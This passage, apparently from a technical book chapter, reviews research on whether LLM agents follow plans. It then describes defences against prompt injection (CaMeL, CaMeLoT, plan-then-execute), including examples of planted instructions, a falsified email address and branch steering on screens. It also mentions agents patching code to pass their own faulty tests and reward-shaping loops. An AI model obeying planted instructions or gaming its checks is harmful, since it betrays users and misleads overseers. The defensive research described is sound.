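- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned, carried out or both.

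Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had read the relevant code. It then navigated, patched and validated. The agent went through all four phases and did nothing else, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Only three phases are in the right order, so the order score is 3/4. Compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

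Another agent read some code, patched it and submitted the result. It skipped two of the four planned phases, so its coverage is 2/4. Its order score is also 2/4, because the formula divides by the number of planned phases, including skipped ones. Skipping a phase therefore lowers compliance through both scores. Compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. If the order score counted only the phases that took place, it would be 1 and compliance would be about 0.79.

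Neither of these agents fixed its bug, but the formula can also penalise good work. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests gets 4/5 for fidelity and 0.93 overall. Devstral-small averaged 0.92 on the bugs it fixed, falling short of 1 almost entirely because of extra phases like this one. The formula also gives full credit for a useless test, because it checks only whether the agent wrote one.

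Compliance was only weakly related to success, and the relationship varied by model. Devstral-small's compliance averaged 0.92 when it fixed the bug and 0.90 when it didn't, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged 0.76 and 0.72. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3's gap, 0.83 to 0.81, could easily be. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less on the bugs it fixed (0.75) than on those it didn't (0.77).

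GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier bugs, where the bug report already explained what was wrong, and followed the plan more closely on difficult ones. Its failures therefore included many runs on hard tasks in which it had followed the plan carefully.

Compliance also depends on the benchmark. In the first version of the study, it was 13% lower on 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that models are less likely to have seen in training. Some of the apparent plan-following on the older benchmark may be a routine that the model learned from similar or identical problems.

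### How often a declared plan survives

Liu and colleagues wrote the plans for their agents. An agent might keep more closely to a plan it wrote itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a model write a plan, putting the plan in its prompt and letting it work in an ordinary ReAct loop.

The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household jobs such as washing a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified is the set of bugs used in the previous study. A plan survived if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in the declared order, no matter how many other actions it took in between.

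| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27% | 53% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| | Qwen | 24% | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| | Gemma | 22% | 92% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 45% | 73% | 39% | 31% | 10% |
| | Qwen | 36% | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% |
| | Gemma | 28% | 70% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 25% | 33% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
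| | Qwen | 24% | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| | Gemma | 12% | 33% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 68% | 85% | 69% | 64% | 45% |
| | Qwen | 42% | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% |
| | Gemma | 61% | 76% | 66% | 54% | 52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents kept to their plans more often on WebArena, though only 42% of the time with Qwen.

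Part of the decline with length occurs because each added step is another chance to depart from the plan. If an agent has an 80% chance of doing each step in its turn, it will follow all of a 4-step plan 41% of the time and all of a 7-step plan 21% of the time. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern quite well. Qwen's and Gemma's fell much faster, so those models were also less reliable at each step of a longer plan.

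Agents were least likely to follow plans with subgoals. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to 49% of its simple step-by-step plans and 1% of those it had divided into subgoals. But the plans with subgoals were also longer, averaging about 10 steps compared with 4 for the others, which could explain much of the difference.

The test for survival was also strict. Most of the ALFWorld plans from DeepSeek and Qwen were of a type the agent was supposed to revise as it went. An agent that found the mug already clean and sensibly skipped the sink could fail the test.

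Even people found these runs hard to judge. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 ALFWorld runs, a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Small errors also add up over a long plan. If the checker misses 5% of completed steps, it will wrongly mark about 40% of perfectly followed 10-step plans as not followed (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

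These problems make the individual percentages rough, but they probably don't explain why most of the longer plans weren't followed. Engineers shouldn't assume that an agent will follow its own plan.

### Keeping to a plan or trying several

Oota and colleagues then moved the plan into outside code. They built four executors:

- The *predefined* executor carries out a complete plan and never changes which steps come next.
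- The *sequential* executor carries out one step at a time and can revise the rest.
- The *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.
- The *search* executor writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a language model judge which attempt went best.

The headline results compare a plan in the prompt with the best of these executors. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.92 with the best executor. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. The best executor on ALFWorld was search, which also gets several attempts, so the gain there may not come entirely from making the agent keep to its plan.

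To separate the two effects, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times on each task and used the same kind of judge to pick an attempt. DeepSeek's results were:

| Setup | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, one attempt | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| No plan, judge picks from three attempts | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined executor | 0.56 | 0.37 |
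| Sequential executor | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search executor | 0.92 | 0.40 |

On ALFWorld, three attempts and a judge raised success by 0.09, less than a fifth of the difference between search and a single attempt without a plan. For Qwen, they accounted for about half of that difference. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both models.

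The predefined executor is the clearest test of keeping to a plan, because it allows no revisions and only one attempt. Compared with putting a plan in the prompt, it raised DeepSeek's success by 0.08 on ALFWorld and 0.01 on SWE-bench Verified. The hierarchical executor did much better, but it made more calls to the model and usually produced more text. No control run let the plain loop generate the same amount of text in a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning.

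The records of completed steps also suggest that agents could succeed without finishing the plan. In the one set of SWE-bench Verified runs where Oota and colleagues measured this, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had about 14 steps. The agents completed 2 of them on average and finished the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks, but they fixed 44% of the bugs. Dividing the work into smaller jobs may have helped even when the agents didn't do most of them.

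Plan ratings didn't explain the differences either. On ALFWorld, a judge rated DeepSeek's in-prompt plans 2.84 out of 3 on average and its search plans 2.53, although search succeeded almost twice as often. For individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never above 0.18.

When DeepSeek chose an executor for each ALFWorld task, it succeeded on 72% of them, compared with 92% when it always used search. Shuffling the models' choices among the tasks did no detectable harm, so there was no sign that they had matched the executor to the task. Giving the models a few examples of good choices usually helped, but asking them to think longer usually didn't.

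Trying every executor also had little advantage over repeating the best one. DeepSeek succeeded on 95% of ALFWorld tasks when it used all four executors on each task and any success counted, compared with 98% for three runs of search. On these benchmarks, a designer would do well to find the executor that works best on average, use it for every task and put any spare effort into extra attempts.

Extra attempts help only if the agent can start again. ALFWorld can be reset after each attempt, but an agent that has bought the wrong train ticket or emailed a customer can't undo the action and try its next plan. The search result is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent would perform in a job with irreversible steps.

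### When the plan is good but the agent still fails

An agent can also be unable to carry out a good plan. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. They gave the agents plans based on steps that human experts had marked as essential.

Even with these plans, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal on only 38.5% of the tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. The plans had about three subgoals each, so an agent with a 73% chance of completing each subgoal would finish about 39% of the plans.

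GPT-5 nano's mistakes were mostly in carrying out individual actions. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't work. Following the plan more closely would not have fixed these errors. Like Firby's and Gat's robots, the agent needed reliable low-level routines.

Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents write their own plans, and replan once if they got stuck. GPT-5 nano succeeded substantially more often after replanning, although its plans became less like the human ones. The share of human steps that its ordinary-language plans matched exactly fell from 61% to 56%. After exploring a site, an agent can base its plan on the buttons that exist, which can make the plan less elegant but easier to carry out.

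Replanning also gave the agent more time to work on the task, so the gain may come partly from the extra attempt, as it did with search. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each subgoal and task had succeeded. Aghzal and colleagues checked a sample of its judgements by hand, but an agent and a judge built on the same model may share some mistakes.

### Learning when to plan

Replanning only after a failure has the drawback Agre and Chapman complained about, and planning before every action wastes effort. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents did worse on long tasks if they planned before every action, and worse still if they never planned. This resembles the Tileworld results, in which how often an agent should reconsider its plan depended on how quickly the world changed and how long thinking took.

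Researchers trained language-model agents to choose when to make a new plan. The agents first learned from written examples of planning at suitable moments, then from reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The trained agents learned from fewer attempts and reached more difficult goals. When people gave them plans, they got further than they could on their own.

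That last result suggests that training can make an agent better at using someone else's plan. Liu and colleagues want more training of this kind, because current models seem to learn particular bug-fixing routines more readily than they learn to follow whatever plan they have. But one game is a narrow test, and an agent trained to plan well in Crafter might still replan at bad times when fixing software.

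The models in the two compliance studies and the web study were small, cheap or dated by late 2026, and none was close to the strongest systems of that time, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Stronger models may keep to longer plans and make fewer mistakes on web pages. Their default behavior may also be more reliable, which would make them depend less on a plan. The percentages above don't show which effect is larger, so a team using a newer model would need to run its own test to find out.

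### Testing your own agent

A useful test needs a set of realistic tasks with results that a program or person can check. Public benchmarks are a poor choice because the model may have learned the answers. The team can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent with no plan, with the plan in the prompt, and with the same plan minus a step that seems important. If all three do equally well, the agent is ignoring the plan or doesn't need it.
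2. If the plan helps, try repeating it every few steps and then enforcing its order in outside code.
3. Give each version the same number of attempts and the same limit on text. If one version can try three plans, the others should get three attempts and the same judge.
4. Run each version several times, because the same agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next.
5. Record coverage, order and extra phases separately, and keep them apart from success.
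6. Read a sample of the runs that departed from the plan, and note what the agent had found out before each departure.

Step 4 matters more than many teams expect. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, Devstral-small got the same result every time on only 308 of the 500 bugs. GPT-5 mini was the most consistent, with the same result every time on 401 bugs.

Suppose a team tries 100 tasks. The agent solves 14 of them only with the plan and 8 only without it, and the plan makes no difference to whether it solves the other 78. The plan seems to help with 6 more tasks than it hurts, but if it had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 29% of the time. With 300 tasks and the same proportions, that figure would fall to about 4%, and the team could be fairly confident that the plan helps.

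The pattern of failures can show where to make changes. If agents follow the plan at first but drift from it after 20 steps, reminders are worth trying. If they keep failing at the same step, they need a better tool or clearer instructions for that step. If they complete the plan and still fail the task, the plan itself is probably wrong, and enforcing it more strictly would make them fail more consistently.

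### When low compliance is good judgement

Each of the four models in Liu and colleagues' study failed to fix some bugs with a plan but fixed them without one. Many of these differences were due to chance, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after the researchers restricted the comparison to bugs with consistent results. In the cases they examined, the plan included a step to reproduce the bug. The agent wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

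An agent that skips a step it does badly may be using good judgement, or it may be recalling the answer from its training, as Liu and colleagues suspected in some of these cases. An agent that relies on recall would look efficient on the benchmark but would skip the same step on a new bug, where it needs the test.

Comparing the success rates of runs that followed the plan and runs that didn't won't settle the matter, because agents depart from plans more often on some tasks than on others. Suppose an agent tends to skip steps on easy tasks, as GPT-5 mini did:

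| Tasks | Followed the plan | Departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 solved (90%) | 24 of 30 solved (80%) |
| Hard | 18 of 40 solved (45%) | 2 of 10 solved (20%) |
| All | 36 of 60 solved (60%) | 26 of 40 solved (65%) |

Within each group of tasks, the agent does worse when it departs from the plan. It seems to do better overall only because most of its departures were on easy tasks. If an agent abandons its plan only when a task is going badly, it is just as easy to conclude wrongly that departures hurt. The safest comparison is to run the same tasks with the plan enforced and with the agent free to depart from it.

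Departing from a plan may also cause trouble when the agent succeeds at the task, if a user approved the plan beforehand or another team is waiting for one of its steps. The success rate doesn't measure this trouble. Usually only a few steps matter in this way, and the designer can enforce them in code outside the agent. For example, a scaffold can block a patch from being submitted until the tests have run, while leaving the agent free to decide how to find the bug.

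## Fixing the plan so that untrusted text cannot change it

Enforcing a plan in outside code can also protect an agent from the text it reads, and this is the strongest current argument for running plans as programs. An agent that handles email or browses the web reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. An email might tell it to forward the user's private files, for example. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

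The attack works because the user's instructions and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel, as *SPA* (2026) explains. In a ReAct loop, both enter the context and can affect the next action. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or try to filter them out, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that these defences mostly depend on what a model has learned and offer no firm guarantee.

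An agent that uses its plan as advice is especially exposed to untrusted text because it reconsiders what to do after everything it reads. This let the hospital robot respond to a nurse halfway down the corridor, but it could also lead an email agent to follow a stranger's instructions.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. One of their six designs, *plan-then-execute*, works as follows:

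1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text.
2. It writes a fixed list of tool calls.
3. The agent makes those calls and no others. Results from one call can affect the contents of a later one, but not which calls the agent makes.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then email John at his work address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes the steps and the recipient. The instruction can still change what the email says. The design also gives no protection if the user pastes a malicious instruction into the request itself.

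Security engineers call this protection *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted text can't introduce steps that weren't in the plan. Its value depends on what the steps can do. A plan to find some files and move them to a folder could still expose private documents if planted text can influence which files the agent moves and where.

### CaMeL, part by part

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, replaces the list of calls with a short computer program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

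- The *planner* is a language model that sees the user's request and writes the program, in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted text that the tools return.
- The *reader* is a second language model, which extracts information from untrusted text, such as a name or a date. It has no tools, and its answers go into variables whose contents the planner can't see.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
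- *Security policies* are rules that the interpreter checks before a tool call. Unlike an agent's policy, a security policy doesn't choose actions. It only allows or blocks them.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the split between planner and reader in 2023. The split protects the steps of a plan but not the data that passes between them, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies.

### Sending a document to Bob

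Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to Bob, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Open Monday's notes and store the text as `notes`.
2. Ask the reader to find Bob's email address in `notes`, and store the answer as `address`.
3. Open the budget and store it as `budget`.
4. Email `budget` to `address`.

If someone adds an instruction to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files, nothing gets deleted, because the program has no step for deleting files and the reader has no tools.

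But suppose someone has replaced Bob's address with their own. The notes now contain no instruction for a filter to detect. The reader correctly extracts the address it finds, the program runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the budget goes to a stranger. *SPA* makes the same point about a payment to a false bank account. Only a security policy can stop this, and the choice of policy matters:

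| Security policy for the email | Notes have Bob's address | Notes have a stranger's address |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends | Sends to the stranger |
| The address must come from a trusted source | Blocks | Blocks |
| The recipient must already be allowed to read the budget, and Bob is | Sends | Blocks |
| The recipient must already be allowed to read the budget, but Bob isn't | Blocks | Blocks |

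In a similar example, Nikolaou and colleagues' system applies the trusted-source rule and rejects a plan to message Bob at an address from a chat channel. The rule is safe, but it also blocks the legitimate request. Checking who may read the file works better, unless the email is meant to share the budget with Bob for the first time. In that case, the user could type the address, or the planner could look it up in a contacts list that strangers can't edit.

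### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, as the program runs. Because the whole program exists before the first call, other software can check every path through it in advance. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, does this.

One example is an agent that handles security alerts. It may cut a computer off from the network only after confirming that it has the right one. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of possible states and searches for any path that reaches the cut-off without a confirmation. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The agent hasn't called any tools at this point, so there is nothing to undo.

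CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for a standard benchmark before the program ran. Others have to be checked during the run because they depend on facts that can change, such as who has access to a file.

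### What the protection costs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the CaMeL paper's results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, 1 of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the category. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only about half the tasks in three categories and 1.4% of travel tasks. The completion percentages probably come from runs under attack, since they match whole numbers of attacked runs. Without undefended runs for comparison, they don't show how much CaMeL reduced task completion.

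Peters-Gill and colleagues ran agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialists. They used no security policies, so the results show the effect of fixing the plan by itself. Each figure is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
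| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Completion also fell on the AgentDojo tasks, and again fell less for these two models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

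Developers of rival defences report larger drops in task completion with CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7% of harmless tasks, while CaMeL completed fewer than half. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues, who were extending CaMeL, found that it completed 49 of the 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and security policies switched on.

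Some of this loss comes from weak planning. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls, and it often stopped after fetching the right information. A better planner could finish many of these tasks without weakening the protection.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that strong models don't need a fixed plan. They note that real attackers can adapt, and that a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model it tested. Even a low attack success rate can be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. At Claude Fable 5's undefended rate of 1.5%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). That risk may be acceptable for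 an agent that only drafts text for its user to read, but not for one that can pay bills.

### When one agent instructs another

All the attacks that got past CaMeL in these tests worked the same way. One agent copied untrusted text into a message to another agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The untrusted text became an instruction even though each agent followed its own fixed plan.

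Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data to agents through separate channels. The instruction might be "Send the attached text to the recipient", while the text itself goes in a variable that the second planner can't see. The interpreter blocks any call that puts tool results in the instruction. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. Task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

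The guarantee still depends on the interpreter's labels, which can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets `reply` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a deadline. If the notes don't mention one, `reply` may keep its trusted label, even though the notes determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits this weakness from CaMeL.

### Agents that operate a computer

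Fixing a plan in advance is much harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. The next click may depend on whether a page has loaded, a menu is open or a cookie notice is in the way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner can often anticipate these possibilities and write a branch for each.

Their programs repeat three steps. A vision model describes the screen, another model checks a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The planner never has access to the screen. Such a program is similar to a universal plan, but it covers only the situations that the planner provided for in one task.

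The programs contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. Each run used only about half of its program.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the defense. With fixed plans, the model solved 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% in a single attempt. Someone who can't tell which attempt worked, or can't undo the others, should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

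They also report a 19% improvement for a small model, UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0%. But the higher score comes from allowing three attempts at each task, and OSWorld counts as successes 30 tasks that it can't score. With one attempt, the defended agent scores 22.0% (81 of 369), slightly below the undefended agent's 24.4%. The defended agent also had a more capable model to write its plans.

The remaining danger resembles the false address in Bob's case. A web page can imitate an ordinary notice, so the vision model gives a wrong description and the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The attacker can't add a new action, but a click already in the plan may land in the wrong place. Security policies are less useful here because "click at this position" could mean almost anything. The researchers tried comparing the screen with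 the page's code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past both.

### Tasks that need a look first

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step, which an ordinary agent could have added but the fixed program couldn't. In other cases, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar. The main program carried on with the wrong data because the planner hadn't included a check.

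Better documentation prevents some of these failures. An ordinary agent can call a tool and see what it returns, but a CaMeL planner has to know the output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to describe each tool's output before CaMeL could do reasonably well.

Documentation won't help if the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a colleague's to-do list. A safer approach is to start with a plan that only reads the list and shows it to the user. The user then picks which items to request, and each request gets its own fixed plan.

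Another system, Fides, calls the planner again before each step but hides the tool results from it. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Fides solved about as many tasks as CaMeL, which makes a single plan. Fides processed 29.6 times as much text as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL.

Some designers use the plan as a reference instead of a program. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner sees only the user's request and the available tools, and lists the actions it expects. The agent chooses its own actions, but software compares each one with the list before the action runs, and a language model judges whether it fits what the user wanted. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts only which tools it might use in the next step, and an auditor takes any departure from that prediction into account.

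These designs can handle surprises better than a fixed program, but they lack its guarantee. A language model can misjudge an unusual action, and planted text that has already influenced ActGuard's agent might also influence its predictions.

### Approval requests

When a policy blocks a call, a designer can let the user decide whether to allow it. In Bob's case, the user might recognise the false address and cancel the email. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that checking is harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen. They base this warning on research into fatigue and privacy notices, and did not test it with users of these agents.

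A broad policy can produce many approval requests. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL failed to complete 48 of the 97 harmless tasks. In 22 of those failures, the program didn't do what the user wanted. Security policies blocked most of the other 26. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks, one of which contains an attack, and a quarter of the harmless ones need approval. The user will get about 250 harmless requests and one dangerous one. A narrower policy that interrupts only 2% of harmless tasks would reduce the 250 to about 20, giving the user a better chance of noticing the attack.

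The timing of an approval request also matters. A user who approves Bob's plan before it runs won't see the false address, because the plan contains only an instruction to use whatever address is in the notes. The user needs to see the request just before the email goes out, with the file, the address and where the address came from: "Send the budget to this address, found in Monday's notes?" CaMeL's labels make it possible to include the source.

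An engineer can look for signs of trouble in the approval log. If users approve nearly everything within a second or two, they have probably stopped reading. If they reject almost nothing after reading carefully, the policy is probably too broad. To check whether users still notice dangerous requests, the engineer can occasionally include a harmless test request with an obviously wrong recipient and count how many catch it.

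## Teaching a learning agent with advice it can outgrow

A fixed plan can protect an agent from a stranger's instructions, but the agent can't improve the plan by using it. A reinforcement learner can improve with practice, but it may need thousands of attempts to discover what a person could have told it in one sentence. Advice can shorten this early period of trial and error. Some advice will be wrong, so the agent needs a way to correct it. How easily it can do that depends on where the designer puts the advice.

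### The Advice Taker

The idea of advising a program is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In November 1958, John McCarthy presented a proposal for a program called the Advice Taker, which people would improve by telling it things instead of rewriting its code. The proposal appeared in print the next year. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described the program as a system for instructing a computer in both declarative sentences, such as "the car is at home", and imperative ones, such as "walk to the car". They also planned a programming language for it, which became LISP.

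McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program would use facts about where he was, where his car was and how far he could walk to deduce that he should walk to the car and then drive. It would rely fully on what people had told it, so if someone had borrowed the car, it would still conclude that he should walk to it. The main remedy was for someone to tell the program that the car was gone.

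### Advice inside a neural network

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let experience do some of this correcting. Their agent used a neural network, a web of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. The network took in sensor readings and estimated the value of each action. A person could add advice at any time:

1. The person watches the agent and writes a suggestion in a simple programming language.
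2. A compiler turns the suggestion into extra units in the network, connected so that the recommended action gets a higher value.
3. The agent goes on learning, and training adjusts the new connections along with the old ones.

One suggestion was to move east and then north if an enemy was nearby to the west and an obstacle nearby to the north. The agent had to move east before the second move applied, so the compiler added a unit that received information from the previous step. Loops worked similarly. A surrounded agent could keep pushing an obstacle east and following it until the agent was free.

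The test world was a grid of seven by seven squares, as Gustafson (2000) describes in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of an earlier version of the work. The agent collected rewards while avoiding or killing enemies, and each game ended after 500 steps or when an enemy caught it. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of class slides on the same version, gives the results. The advised agents trained for 1,000 games before the advice and 2,000 after it, while the unadvised agent trained for 3,000:

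| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies killed | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Moves towards distant objects | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Killing enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Escaping when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The best advice raised the total reward by 52%. As expected, advice on killing enemies almost tripled the number killed, and advice on escaping gave the longest survival. Agents ended with about the same score whether they received the advice at the start, after 1,000 games or after 2,000.

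Gustafson objected that the extra units might need more training, so the method might not reduce the number of games an agent needs. The table doesn't show how many games each agent took to reach a particular score, so it can't settle this, but it does show that advised agents did better after the same 3,000 games. All four pieces of advice were sensible, so the scores don't show how long an agent would take to recover from bad advice.

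### How long bad advice lasts

Suppose the east corridor is really worth 6 to the hospital robot and the west corridor is worth 8. Someone recommends the east corridor, and the designer adds 4 to its estimated value, so the robot starts with an estimate of 10 for east and 8 for west. After each trip, the robot moves its estimate for that corridor one-tenth of the way towards the result. After seven trips east, the estimate has fallen to 7.9 and the robot switches to the west corridor. If the designer had added 8 instead of 4, the switch would have taken 14 trips.

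A mistaken warning can last much longer. Suppose a warning against the west corridor lowers the robot's estimate for west from 8 to 4, while its estimate for east is correct at 6. The robot again needs seven trips to correct the mistake, but they must be trips west, which it now avoids. If it picks a corridor at random on one trip in ten, it will go west on one trip in twenty, so seven trips west will take about 140 trips in all.

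Warnings may still be worth giving despite this drawback when the danger is real, since without one the robot would have to learn about the stairs by falling down them. But a designer who doesn't trust a warning should make sure the agent sometimes tests it where that is safe.

### Why a bonus can send an agent in circles

*Reward shaping* puts the advice into the reward. The designer gives the agent extra reward for making progress, so it doesn't have to reach the goal by luck before it learns anything.

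The obvious way to advise a learning agent, rewarding it for apparent progress, often goes wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards its destination. It learned to ride in a loop, because it earned a bonus when moving towards the destination and lost nothing when moving away. A soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball may likewise collect it again and again without trying to score, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

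This kind of bad advice is permanent. If the hospital robot gets an extra 4 points every time it takes the east corridor, east really does earn it a total of 10 points, so more experience will only make it more certain that east is better.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and gave one that avoids them. The designer first gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for situations that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from *s* to *s'*, it receives the bonus

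*F* = γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the *discount*, the factor by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is one step away counts as 9 now.

Suppose a doorway has a potential of 1, the corridor outside has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. When the robot enters the doorway, its bonus is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When it goes back out, its bonus is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later. The total bonus for going in and out is therefore zero. Without γ in the formula, the robot would gain 1 and then lose only 0.9, so it could earn a small net bonus by going in and out repeatedly.

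The same cancellation works on any route. Over two steps, from *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potential of the middle situation cancels out, and on a longer route every potential except the first and last cancels in the same way. If the designer sets the potential to 0 when the task ends, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀) whichever route the agent takes. For example, if two routes are worth 8 and 6 and the starting potential is 2, shaping changes their values to 6 and 4. The first route is still better by 2, so the best policy doesn't change.

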